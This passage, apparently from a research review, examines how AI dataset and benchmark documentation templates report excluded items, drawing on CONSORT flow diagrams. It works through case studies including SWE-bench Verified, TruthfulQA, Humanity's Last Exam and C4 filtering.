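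The 2009 diagrams showed that a figure can still have empty boxes, so a good template has to make omissions obvious. Hopewell and colleagues noticed that authors often combined people lost to follow-up with people who had stopped treatment and suggested separating the two more clearly. Toerien and colleagues struggled to compare losses because authors used "lost to follow-up" in different ways.

Editors don't need to know the subject to check whether reported numbers add up. For example, the abstract of the paper on the *PLOS ONE* trial says that the journal accepted 762 manuscripts, but the two groups it lists, 340 and 332, add up to 672. Readers can spot this mistake because the paper gives all three numbers. An online form could reject such an entry automatically, just as Jinnath and Zhao propose disabling the follow-up questions once an author answers "no" to the general one.

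Arithmetic checks need some flexibility, however. In a quarter of the trials that Toerien and colleagues reviewed, the analysis included more people than the investigators had assessed for the outcome. A rigid form would have rejected these numbers, although the investigators had legitimately filled in missing results with estimates. Researchers can also report correct totals but give dishonest reasons for the exclusions.

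Shorter checklists may also be easier to enforce. In a study by Hair and colleagues, assessors had to answer 108 questions about each manuscript, and on one question they agreed no more often than chance would predict. Hair and colleagues suggest starting with a few of the most important items. They also found that requesting the checklist, even without checking it, increased the median time a manuscript spent in the editorial office from six days to nine.

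## What dataset and evaluation documentation asks for today

Templates for documenting AI datasets and evaluations cover exclusions much less thoroughly than CONSORT does. Most have a place for the final number of items, and several have one for describing filtering, but almost none have one for the number of items removed.

We can compare the templates by whether they include requests for the size of the candidate pool, the number of items lost at each stage, the reasons for those losses, any composition shift, and any run-time exclusions.

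Composition shift, a change in the mix of items, matters for datasets because it can change the overall score, but a trial's flow diagram has no box for it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that on AIR 2024, a benchmark of harmful requests, GPT-4o refused 81.1% of requests about self-harm and 48.9% of those about violence or extremism. With 100 requests of each kind, its overall refusal rate would be 65.0%. If a filter removed half of the requests about violence or extremism, the rate would rise to 70.4% without any change in the model.

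### Templates for datasets

Much of current practice goes back to *Datasheets for Datasets*, which Gebru and colleagues first circulated in 2018 and published in a journal in 2021. It lists questions that dataset creators answer in prose. They give the total number of instances and state whether these are a sample from a larger set. If so, they describe the larger set and judge whether the sample represents it. If it does not, they explain why, for example because they withheld some instances. A later question covers preprocessing, with the removal of instances as one example.

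These questions cover some of the reasons for exclusions and partly address composition shift. But creators can describe the larger set without giving its size. A team that kept 635 of 1,296 prompts, as in *Beyond the Payload*, could answer every question truthfully without reporting the larger number.

The datasheet also includes a question about whether the creators saved the raw data. This is useful because researchers need copies of the removed items to test models on them.

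*Data Cards* (2022), by Pushkarna and colleagues at Google, is a more structured format that covers how creators collected the data, including their criteria for inclusion, exclusion and filtering. Croissant (2024), from the industry consortium MLCommons, is a format that software can read. Its main fields describe a dataset's files and records, and an extension on responsible AI has a free-text field for preprocessing, such as filtering out incomplete entries. A program could easily check that numbers add up if they were listed separately, but this is hard to do when they are described in free text.

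### Templates for benchmarks and evaluations

Readers of a benchmark score need to know how the builders made the test and how the evaluators ran it. *BetterBench* (2024) deals mainly with how benchmarks are made. Of the 46 criteria it rates them against, one covers whether the builders document data collection or prompt design, but none covers how many candidate items they discarded.

Audit Cards and EvalCards, both from 2025, deal with evaluation reports. Audit Cards record the circumstances of an evaluation, such as limits on computing resources and arrangements for independent review. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) compared 15 existing formats and tools in *Evaluation Cards* and classified benchmark construction as outside the scope of both Audit Cards and EvalCards.

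STREAM is a reporting standard for the documents that AI companies publish alongside new models. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues consulted 23 experts to develop it, and their paper, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), applies it first to tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They name CONSORT as a precedent and cite Merck's handling of the Vioxx data as a warning about what companies can do by presenting evidence selectively.

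STREAM's summary checklist has no question about items removed from the test or answers removed from the results, though such exclusions are the main content of a CONSORT flow diagram. Under test construction, companies report the number and type of items, the scoring method, and how they created and checked the grading criteria. Under model performance, they report average or maximum scores, a measure of uncertainty, and the number of runs.

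Suppose a company runs a 200-question test and drops 15 questions because a safety filter blocked the model's answers. It could correctly report 185 items and the number of runs. Its answers to two other questions, about quality control and the safety measures active during testing, might reveal part of what happened, but a reader would have to guess that these had affected the number of items.

McCaslin and colleagues discuss a related issue, changes to existing tests. Their example is a multiple-choice benchmark on laboratory protocols, which OpenAI converted into open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such changes can improve a test, but note that outsiders cannot follow them without good documentation. Dropping questions can also improve a test, but it needs the same documentation for outsiders to follow it.

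Evaluation Cards, the newest of these formats, combines information about benchmarks, test runs and models in one online record. Reuel and colleagues based its framework on 52 papers about evaluation practice, chosen from 748 candidates. The framework's headings follow an evaluation from design to publication. Some, such as "task types & item development" and "mitigations & adaptations", could cover exclusions, but none is specifically about discarded items.

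The online platform covers less than the framework because it includes only information likely to appear in published documents. Decisions made during the process, such as pilot runs and changes partway through a test, belong in linked records such as preregistrations, plans researchers file before a study begins. Reuel and colleagues argue that people would resist filling in fields for which nothing has been published, and that this kind of burden held back earlier templates.

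That is a reasonable way to get a tool adopted, but it will not reveal many removal counts, because the platform cannot collect counts that builders never publish. In medicine, Hopewell and colleagues suggested that researchers may have started recording the number of people assessed for eligibility only after being asked to report it.

The *Evaluation Cards* paper shows why such records are useful. Its abstract mentions 10 interviews and 101,843 evaluation results, while its introduction mentions 12 interviews and 101,955 results. Without an explanation, a reader can't tell whether someone removed 112 results or the two counts come from different dates.

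Yu and colleagues offer a checklist specifically for safety benchmarks. Its 37 items include the sources of the prompts, the agreement between human raters, and the random seeds used in sampling. One item covers "excluded risks", meaning dangers the benchmark does not test, such as manipulation over a long conversation. This item concerns the benchmark's scope, so readers would not learn from it about prompts that the builders collected and then removed.

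In the checklist's worked example, AIR 2024 fully meets 7 items, partly meets 15 and fails 15. According to the assessment, language models wrote most of the benchmark's prompts and humans reviewed them. The number of prompts the reviewers rejected does not affect the rating, because no checklist item covers it.

### Official guidance

#### The US draft standard on documentation

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary draft standard on documenting datasets and models in July 2026. NIST plans to submit a final version to the committees that prepare international standards. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) sets out a short general template and a more detailed "default profile". Each field in the profile is required, recommended or optional, sometimes depending on the circumstances.

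Several fields in the default profile for datasets are relevant to exclusions:

| Field | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset size | Number of instances included | Optional |
| Sampling procedure | How the creators selected instances | Optional |
| Data preprocessing | Changes made before inclusion, such as cleaning and filtering | Recommended if there was any |
| Data quality control | How the creators found and handled errors and wrong labels | Optional |
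| Data validation | Quality and suitability, including the adequacy of the data distribution | Required if the dataset has an intended use |
| Change log | Changes after the first release, possibly with reasons | Optional |

The standard has no field for the size of the candidate pool or the number of items removed. The final size is optional, so the documentation for *Beyond the Payload* could conform to the standard without giving either 1,296 or 635. The section on composition and provenance is required, but any entry satisfies the requirement. The validation field could show that a dataset is unbalanced, but not whether filtering caused the imbalance.

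If builders delete a faulty prompt the day after release, the change log is a natural place to record the deletion and the reason, but a deletion made the day before release becomes part of a general description of preprocessing.

The draft's preprocessing field can hold a full account of every removal, and creators may add their own fields. Any interested group can also write a new profile for a particular kind of dataset, adding fields and making optional ones compulsory. A profile for safety benchmarks could require removal counts without changing the underlying standard.

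Amironesei and Dunietz also recommend documenting a dataset throughout its development. This would suit removal counts, which are easy to record when a filter runs and may be hard to reconstruct months later. But they also advise organisations to publish only information that is relevant, useful and appropriate for the public, which a builder could cite as a reason to leave out the counts.

Under the profile for models, a company that alters a benchmark before using it should refer to the original dataset's documentation and list any fields that differ. A company that removed questions before a test would therefore have a reason to report the change, at least if the original documentation gave the number of items. The profile has no field for answers that evaluators dropped after the test.

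#### The US draft on running benchmarks

In January 2026 NIST released a separate draft on running automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers how to choose benchmarks, run them, and analyse and report the results. Comments closed on March 31, and an international guide published in July still cited the January draft. In August NIST opened a consultation on another evaluation framework, NIST AI 200-2 (NIST, 2026).

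One recommendation in AI 800-2 could expose run-time exclusions. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes it as advice to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". Item-level results let readers count the unscored items. In the earlier example, a complete file would have a row for each of the benchmark's 1,400 items, including the 70 without a score. If the evaluators deleted the 70 unscored rows before publishing the file, only a reader who knew the benchmark's full size would notice.

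The draft also describes releasing transcripts, the full records of what a model did during a test, as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers strongly support this, and used transcripts from a customer-service benchmark to find that incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation, which the final accuracy scores would not have shown. Transcripts could also show whether a missing score came from a refusal, a technical failure or a faulty scoring program.

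They also want evaluators to run each task several times and publish the variation between runs as well as the average. They used five runs per task in their own research. Run-time exclusions matter more under this advice, because dropping failed attempts could make an unreliable model look consistent. A model that succeeds on three attempts and crashes on two has a success rate of 60% if the crashes count as failures and 100% if they are excluded.

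#### The international network's guide

*Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is written for outside organisations that test language models. The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

The guide covers the use of existing automated tests and explicitly excludes how to build them. It also excludes refusal tests, tests of AI agents, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Many of the safety benchmarks discussed so far fall into one of these groups. The guide's practices may still be useful for those benchmarks, but the network did not write it for them.

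Within its scope, the guide covers testing in more detail than most templates do. Evaluators often try several prompts and settings to find out what a model can do. The network wants them to keep clear records of which settings they tried, which they discarded, and why they chose the final one. It also wants them to document problems during a test, decide whether to rerun the affected parts, and record how they responded.

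Discarding a setting can bias a result in much the same way as excluding an item. If an evaluator tries ten prompts and reports only the best score, that score may partly reflect luck. To address this, the guide tells evaluators to adjust their methods on one set of items and take the final score from another. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of a benchmark for tuning and 20–30% for the final score.

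On a benchmark with 1,000 items, the reported score might therefore come from only 250. If a model's true harmful rate were 20%, the 95% margin of error would be about 5 points on those 250 items, compared with 2.5 on the full benchmark. Readers need to know which number applies. The guide asks evaluators who make their own split to document it clearly and explain how they allocated the items, so this is one stage where it does call for an account of where items went. It does not specify that records of discarded settings should be public.

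The guide also tells evaluators to check a benchmark's quality and difficulty before choosing it, partly using information about how it was built. Any difficulty filtering would be important to this check, but evaluators depend on what the builders wrote down, and the templates for builders ask for little about filtering.

#### The EU rules

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act (2024) covers the data that companies use to train, validate and test high-risk systems. It requires suitable practices for collecting, labelling and cleaning the data and for identifying gaps, and the data must be sufficiently representative for its purpose. Annex XI requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to document how they obtained, selected and filtered their data, and to state the number of data points. This documentation is for regulators and need not be public.

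These rules cover filtering methods, and Article 10 also covers the quality of the remaining data, but they don't require anyone to report how many items each filter removed. They apply to companies that supply AI systems and models, so an academic group that publishes a benchmark would usually not have to follow them.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice also covers testing of the most capable models. According to a summary by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the code requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Trialists use the first two terms to describe what exclusions can damage. A company that selectively dropped failed runs would have trouble showing internal validity to anyone who knew about it. But an outsider would still need the exclusion figures to judge whether a particular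 test met the requirement.

### How the templates compare

In the table below, "in part" means that a template covers related information, or covers it only at some stages. The entries for STREAM come from its summary checklist, and those for Evaluation Cards come from its framework headings.

| Template or rule | Size of candidate pool | Number lost at each stage | Reasons | Composition shift | Run-time exclusions |
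|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Datasheets for Datasets* | No; describes the larger set | No | In part | In part; whether a sample is representative | No |
| Croissant, with its extension | No | No | In part; free text on preprocessing | No | No |
| STREAM (McCaslin and colleagues) | No; final number only | No | No | No | No; number of runs only |
| Evaluation Cards (Reuel and colleagues) | No heading | No heading | No heading | No heading | In part; run logs and changes |
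| Safety benchmark checklist (Yu and colleagues) | No | No | No; untested risks only | No | No |
| NIST documentation draft (Amironesei and Dunietz) | No; final number optional | No | In part; filtering decisions | No; final distribution only | No |
| Guide to automated tests (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science) | Outside its scope | In part; data splits | In part; splits and discarded settings | Outside its scope | In part; problems and reruns |
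| EU AI Act | No; final number for general-purpose models | No | In part; filtering methods | In part; representativeness and gaps | No |

The column for reasons has the most partial answers. But readers need counts to calculate worst-case bounds, and builders can truthfully say they "removed low-quality prompts" whether they removed 2% of the pool or 60%.

### What builders actually report

Documentation templates help little if people leave them blank. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI datasets, encourages creators to publish a "dataset card" with each dataset. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024) analysed 7,433 of these cards in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*. Creators had filled in every section that the site's community recommends for 86.0% of the 100 most downloaded datasets, compared with 7.9% of datasets with no downloads. This may be because creators document popular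 datasets more carefully, or because good documentation attracts users.

A completed dataset card can still omit exclusions. Hugging Face's template includes a suggestion to describe any criteria for selecting or filtering data, but this is a small part of a longer section, which creators can fill in by explaining only where the data came from.

Reuel and colleagues used their platform to examine public information on 635 benchmarks, not just safety benchmarks. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the information listed in their schema. Software assembled the records from online catalogues, Hugging Face pages and papers, using a language model to organise the material, so some blanks may be information the software missed. Even with a generous allowance for such errors, typical documentation would be thin.

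Reports of test runs were also incomplete. Reuel and colleagues looked for basic settings needed to repeat a test, such as the prompt template and maximum answer length. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported a result, the developers gave 0.0% of these settings and the outside evaluators gave 16.6%.

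Missing details make disagreements between reported scores hard to explain. For 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations reported on the same metric, their scores differed by more than the platform's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Different prompts, settings or decisions about which failed answers to drop could explain this. Readers cannot tell these explanations apart if the reports include neither the settings nor the number of answers scored.

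In one of two 2026 surveys of safety benchmarks, Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 72 (34%) explicitly described risks they did not cover. They also found that 198 (94%) acknowledged some source of uncertainty, usually in a disclaimer. But a disclaimer about noisy judges or a small sample doesn't show how many items the builders removed. Yu and colleagues recorded whether each benchmark used fixed data, graded harms by severity or relied on single questions, but not whether its builders had reported removals.

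*AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 safety benchmarks. It records how many samples each benchmark contains and how the builders created them, but not how many candidates they started with or excluded. The catalogue therefore can't explain why 165 of the benchmarks are only in English. Some builders may have removed prompts in other languages, as *Chain of Risk* did, while others may never have collected any. A flow record would count the removed prompts as exclusions, but never having collected any is a limit on the sources.

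The catalogue also shows that metrics with the same name can have different denominators. Some benchmarks calculate an attack success rate from every successful attempt to get past a model's safeguards, while others first merge attempts that use the same strategy. Merging duplicates after the test is a run-time exclusion. Solanke recommends publishing an exact definition of each benchmark's metrics, including how individual results are combined. That definition would be a sensible place to state which answers count toward the total.

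No study appears to have counted how many safety datasets report their exclusions. The 10.7% figure for completeness cannot be used to estimate this, because it covers benchmarks of every kind and many types of information. The checklist answers that Magnusson and colleagues analysed cannot be used either, because they were authors' unchecked claims about datasets of all kinds.

Researchers could make a first estimate by randomly sampling papers from either survey's list and checking each for the five kinds of information. Older benchmarks would be the hardest to assess fairly. Solanke classifies 137 of the 195 code repositories and 96 of the Hugging Face datasets as stale, and builders of a neglected benchmark who never published their removal counts may no longer have the files needed to work them out.

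## What filtering has done to benchmark scores and datasets

Documentation templates call for little information about exclusions, so we can see what a filter did only when builders published the details or outsiders worked them out. In the best-known cases, the effect depended on what the filter selected for. Reviewers who removed faulty coding tasks made one benchmark's scores more accurate. Keeping only the questions that models got wrong put the model used for filtering at a disadvantage in one benchmark and probably left another with many faulty answers.

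### Removing faulty tasks from SWE-bench

SWE-bench tests whether an AI agent can fix real software problems. Each task comes from an issue that developers have already resolved in one of 12 public Python projects. The agent receives the issue's description and the project's code, and passes if its fix satisfies a set of tests it cannot see. OpenAI used the benchmark in its Preparedness Framework, the company's system for tracking dangerous capabilities, to judge how well models could act autonomously. A benchmark that makes models look weaker than they are could therefore hide a growing risk.

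Some of the hidden tests were unfair. In one task, the agent's code had to produce a warning with the exact wording that the original developers had settled on in a discussion the agent never saw.

*Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that OpenAI recruited 93 software developers to review 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks, with three developers for each task. They rated how vague the description was and how likely the tests were to reject a correct solution. OpenAI removed a task if any reviewer saw a serious problem. The developers flagged 38.3% of tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. Many tasks had both problems, and OpenAI removed 68.3% in total.

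| Stage | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Reviewed | 1,699 |
| Removed as faulty | about 1,160 |
| Passed the review | about 539 |
| Left out of the final selection | about 39 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 |

OpenAI published the first and last numbers and the percentage removed, which is enough to calculate the others.

GPT-4o solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of the verified version, using the best of several publicly available agent programs. The equation for the size of the error in the section on selective removal also gives GPT-4o's approximate success rate on the removed tasks. If 31.7% of tasks passed the review and GPT-4o solved 33.2% of those, it must have solved about 8% of the rest to reach 16% overall. The removed tasks were therefore much harder to pass, but some were possible.

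OpenAI acknowledges that the review was probably too strict. It removed a task whenever even one of three reviewers objected. If each reviewer independently objected to 10% of sound tasks, this rule would remove 27% of them.

The review also changed the mix of tasks. The developers estimated that 22.2% of the 1,699 tasks would take an experienced engineer more than an hour, but only 45 of the final 500 (9%) were that long. OpenAI had kept as many long tasks as it could, so the review must have removed most of them. About 12% of the long tasks remained, compared with 37% of the shorter ones. Long tasks may have more ways to go wrong, but they are also the most informative about autonomy.

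The drop in the share of long tasks, from 22.2% to 9%, explains only a little of GPT-4o's improvement. Even if the model had solved none of the long tasks, this change would have raised its score from 16% to only about 18.7%. OpenAI also found that success rates, averaged over the agent programs it tested, rose within difficulty bands, most clearly in the two easiest bands, which had the most tasks. Most of the improvement therefore probably came from removing unfair tasks.

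This filter made the benchmark more valid. The reviewers judged the tasks themselves, not whether a particular model had passed them. OpenAI published all the reviewers' ratings, so anyone who thinks the rule was too strict can apply a looser one.

#### The 2026 audit

SWE-bench Verified still had many faulty tasks. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended that other developers stop too. The best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures.

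At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details of the solution that the agent had no reason to choose. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention, and the remaining seven had other problems.

At least 16.4% of the 500 tasks were therefore flawed, even though the first review had removed two-thirds of the candidate tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had estimated the share at 5% to 10%, partly because three people had already checked each task.

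The 59.4% figure can't be generalized to the whole benchmark, because the audit covered only tasks that a strong model often failed. Faulty tasks are more common in such a group, just as wrong answer keys are. The audit was also one-sided, because reviewing failures works well for finding tests that reject correct solutions but rarely finds tests that accept wrong ones.

The other problem was that some of the tasks had appeared in the models' training data. All the leading models OpenAI examined could reproduce the original fix or details of the description for certain tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the description did not explicitly specify, and the model's written reasoning included information about this setting from the project's release notes.

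Those 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points. Removing the flawed tasks now would make the benchmark fairer to models that have never seen it. But it would also remove some of the clearest evidence of memorisation, because a model that solves a nearly impossible task has probably seen the answer.

Evaluators don't all use the same number of tasks from the same benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page gives results for 484 of the 500 tasks, the ones it has validated on its own infrastructure. A model that solved 80% of those would score between 77.4% and 80.6% on all 500. The difference is small, but it could change the order of two models with similar scores.

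### TruthfulQA and the model used as a filter

TruthfulQA tests whether language models repeat popular misconceptions, such as the idea that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly and tried them on the largest version of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters). They discarded the questions that it consistently answered correctly and kept 437. They then used what they had learned to write 380 more, without testing them on the model.

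Most builders who filter by difficulty publish only the questions that pass the filter. Lin and colleagues also included unfiltered questions by the same writers, so readers can compare the two sets. They report each model's average truth score for the whole benchmark and for the unfiltered questions, from which we can calculate its score on the filtered ones. A score of 1 means every answer was true.

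| Model | Filtered questions (calculated) | Unfiltered questions | All 817 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters | 0.29 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion (the filter) | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.26 |

The model used as the filter scored about twice as high on the unfiltered questions, a difference of 14 points. The other models in the table scored 1 to 9 points higher. The largest GPT-3 was less truthful than the 6.7-billion-parameter version on the whole benchmark but more truthful on the unfiltered questions.

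That reversal matters because the paper's best-known finding was that larger models were generally less truthful. The filter exaggerated this trend for GPT-3 but did not create it, since the two smallest GPT-3 models each still beat the largest on the unfiltered questions. The trend also appeared in another organisation's GPT-Neo and GPT-J models, which Lin and colleagues had not used as a filter. These models' scores on the unfiltered questions fell from 0.38 for the smallest to 0.29 for the largest.

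Lin and colleagues also checked whether odd phrasing was causing models to answer incorrectly. They changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia with the same structure. Larger models did better than smaller ones on the altered questions, which suggests that phrasing was not the main cause. Rewording the original questions made little difference to the scores.

The gap between the filtered and unfiltered questions could understate the effect of filtering. The writers had just learned what fooled GPT-3, so they may have chosen similar questions for the unfiltered set even without testing them.

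The paper also omits the number of questions that the writers discarded. The largest GPT-3 had answered those correctly, so its score on all the questions they tested would have been higher than 0.14. If they discarded 100 questions and the model would answer all of them correctly again, that score would be about 0.30. If they discarded 400, it would be 0.55. Readers need the count to work out how often GPT-3 repeated misconceptions across all the tested questions, and not just on those it had failed.

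Outsiders can't easily work out now what the filtering removed. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) describes an attempt to write new questions equivalent to those in an existing benchmark, to test whether models had been trained on the originals. The researchers could reproduce only the unfiltered part, because the version of GPT-3 used as the filter was no longer available. Companies regularly withdraw models, so a difficulty filter based on a commercial model may be impossible to repeat within a few years, whereas a list of the discarded questions would still be usable.

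### Humanity's Last Exam

Phan and colleagues used a stricter filter on a much larger scale for *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of expert-level questions in many subjects. People from around the world submitted questions, and the organisers tested each one on several leading models before accepting it. Every model had to fail a question that required an exact answer. For multiple-choice questions, the organisers allowed one model to answer correctly, in case it had guessed.

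This allowance makes a large difference. If four models guess at random on a question with five options, at least one will be correct 59% of the time, so a rule requiring every model to fail the question would reject most of the questions that none of them could answer without guessing. Two or more will be correct only 18% of the time.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Attempts to submit a question | over 70,000 |
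| Questions sent to human reviewers | about 13,000 |
| Questions at public release | 3,000 |
| Questions in the final public set | 2,500 |

Phan and colleagues give all of these figures except the 3,000, which comes from Scale AI, one of the two organisations behind the benchmark. The first row counts attempts, which could include several versions of the same question, so the number of different questions is unknown. The final set is about 19% of the questions that reached human review. The other 81% includes both questions that reviewers rejected and questions that the organisers kept private to check whether models had been trained on the public ones.

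These counts are better than those reported for most benchmarks, but they do not include reasons for each loss, and readers cannot tell from them how many of the 2,500 answers are correct.

#### Disputed answers in chemistry and biology

FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, noticed errors in Humanity's Last Exam while testing its agents. It then checked the chemistry and biology questions that had no images and found that about 29% (±3.7 points) had answers that conflicted with published research. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis, and later released a smaller set of questions it had checked.

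The Decoder also reports that the exam's original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully verify the answer. Such limited review works badly with a difficulty filter, which tends to collect wrong answers that only the reviewers could catch afterwards. FutureHouse blamed the incentive to write questions that models could not answer.

Phan and colleagues responded by revising their paper and running their own checks. They estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers in the public set, and with about 18% in a sample of biology, chemistry and health questions. They argued that one reviewer is not enough for this kind of question, since the evidence for an answer may be in an old paper that only some experts know. If they had counted every question to which a single expert objected, the figure for that sample would have been 25%.

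That difference explains much of the dispute. The 25% is just below FutureHouse's range of roughly 25.3% to 32.7%, so the two teams may have seen similar questions and applied different standards. Phan and colleagues are right that one objection does not prove an answer wrong, but even their lower figure is high for an answer key. If all the answers behind the 15.4% were wrong, a flawless model would score about 85%.

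#### Repairing the exam

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) from the Chinese technology company Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions. Experts checked each question and its answer, and several models attempted each question eight times. The experts accepted 668 questions (27%) unchanged. They corrected another 1,143 (46%) after two teams independently proposed repairs. They could not settle the remaining 689 (28%).

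These numbers do not mean that three-quarters of the original answers were wrong. The reviewers were deliberately cautious about accepting a question, and they labelled faults in the explanation separately from faults in the question or the answer. An unresolved question may also be sound if the team lacked the right expert.

Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised exam. On questions where the original wording or answer was wrong, they gained 30 to 40 points. If the corrections didn't affect scores on the other questions, these gains would mean that about a quarter of the questions had faulty wording or a wrong answer. That is more than Phan and colleagues' 15.4%, although their figure measures disagreement with the answers.

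The revised scores may be slightly too high. The reviewers could see where models disagreed with the original answer, which probably helped them find errors that had lowered the models' scores. They had less help finding wrong original answers that the models had also given. Fergusson and colleagues' standard for excluding patients would have required the reviewers not to know the results. Zhai and colleagues did reduce the risk by leaving the final decision on each question to human experts.

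The 689 unresolved questions were handled unusually well. They were published separately, with labels giving the source of the uncertainty and the kind of expert who could resolve it. Readers can include them, leave them out, or calculate the score both ways.

Leaving out the unresolved questions would change the mix of subjects. The team repaired questions only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where experts can usually agree on an answer, and tended to put questions from less settled fields in the unresolved group. A score on the other 1,811 questions would therefore mostly reflect subjects in which answers are easy to verify.

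### Filters on training data

Builders also filter the text used to train models, usually with automatic rules because there is too much for people to read. The best-studied example is C4, a collection of web pages that Google assembled for training language models. One of Google's rules was to drop every page that contained a word from a public list of obscene or otherwise "bad" words.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 with and without this rule. The rule cut the collection from 395 million documents to 365 million, a loss of about 8%, but it removed 21% of the text. Long pages are more likely to contain at least one listed word, and the removed pages were on average more than three times as long as those kept. Reporting only the number of documents would therefore understate how much the filter removed.

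Dodge and colleagues used software to estimate each document's dialect from its word use. The rule removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in English associated with Hispanic writers, but only 6.2% of those in English associated with white writers. The software can be wrong, but such errors would not easily produce a gap this large.

The list removed much text that it was not meant to catch. Dodge and colleagues sorted a sample of 100,000 excluded documents into groups by topic, and found that groups of mainly sexual material made up only 31% of the sample. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics. The list was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people, and a manual check found that many of these pages were neither sexual nor offensive.

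This filter harmed the dataset in a way that readers could not have learned from Google's description of the rule. "We removed pages containing obscene words" is true and sounds reasonable, but readers also needed to know whose pages those were. Dodge and colleagues could find out because the word list was public and the original web pages were still available, whereas the filter for TruthfulQA depended on a model that no longer exists.

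Sometimes text is filtered only to change the mix. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed material related to biological weapons before training a set of models with 6.9 billion parameters. They first used a list of technical terms to find documents that might be hazardous, then used a trained classifier to decide which of those to remove. This saved computing time because most documents never reached the classifier.

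The filtered models were much harder to adapt for dangerous uses, resisting up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of text about biological threats. They showed no measurable loss of ability in other areas. They could still use dangerous information when a prompt included it, so the filter does not protect against a user who already has the relevant documents.

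Builders cannot publish material like this for outsiders to inspect, but they can still document a two-stage filter. Without revealing the hazardous text, they can report how many documents the list selected, how many of those the classifier removed, and how often the classifier was wrong on an expert-labelled sample. Separate counts also help readers judge where mistakes are likely. A dangerous document that contains none of the listed terms never reaches the classifier, so improving the classifier would not catch it. The filter can wrongly remove a harmless biology paper only if the paper contains listed terms.

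### Losses while a test is running

The filters described so far removed test questions, tasks or training text. Once testing starts, individual results can also go missing because of technical failures, refusals, or a decision that a model has broken the rules.

#### A trial that ran out of credit

In *Prompt Compression in Production Task Orchestration*, Johnson and Lee (2026) report an AI experiment and include a full CONSORT flow diagram. Language model providers charge by the amount of text a model reads and writes, so they tested whether companies could save money by shortening the instructions they send. They randomly assigned real instructions from a business system to six groups, kept the original wording in one, and shortened the instructions in a different way in each of the other five.

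| Stage | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Collected from two systems | 1,577 |
| Removed: too short | 58 |
| Removed: the original task had failed, timed out or otherwise did not qualify | 172 |
| Removed: test or error records | 10 |
| Removed: exact duplicates | 138 |
| Randomised | 1,199 |
| Lost: no answer from the model | 841 |
| Analysed | 358 |

The numbers add up at every stage, and they show that the trial lost 70% of what it randomised, far above the 20% that trialists consider dangerous. This happened mainly because the account that paid for the model ran out of credit. The first 358 requests succeeded, and all later ones failed.

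The failures were unrelated to how the instructions had been shortened, and each group lost between 138 and 142 of its 200 instructions. The comparison between the groups is therefore probably fair, but with about 60 instructions left in each, it is much less precise than Johnson and Lee had planned.

The 358 were not a random sample of the 1,199. Johnson and Lee compared the two sets and found that the analysed instructions were less than half as long on average. Of the shortest third of the instructions, 69% received an answer, compared with 1.5% of the longest third. Every instruction to break a task into parts was among the 358, but none of the 310 instructions for checking, reviewing and several other kinds of work were. The requests had evidently gone out in an order related to their type and length, so particular kinds of instruction went unanswered when the money ran out.

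The main finding was that cutting instructions to about half their length reduced costs by 27.9%. That result applies to short instructions of a few types and may not hold for long ones, which a company would gain most from shortening. Sending the requests in random order would have avoided this problem at no extra cost.

A flow diagram alone would have been misleading here, since "lost because of a billing error" sounds unrelated to the result. Only comparing the two sets reveals the problem. Johnson and Lee put the diagram and the comparison in the body of their paper, but the abstract refers only to 358 successful runs "drawn from" a larger set, which readers could easily mistake for deliberate sampling.

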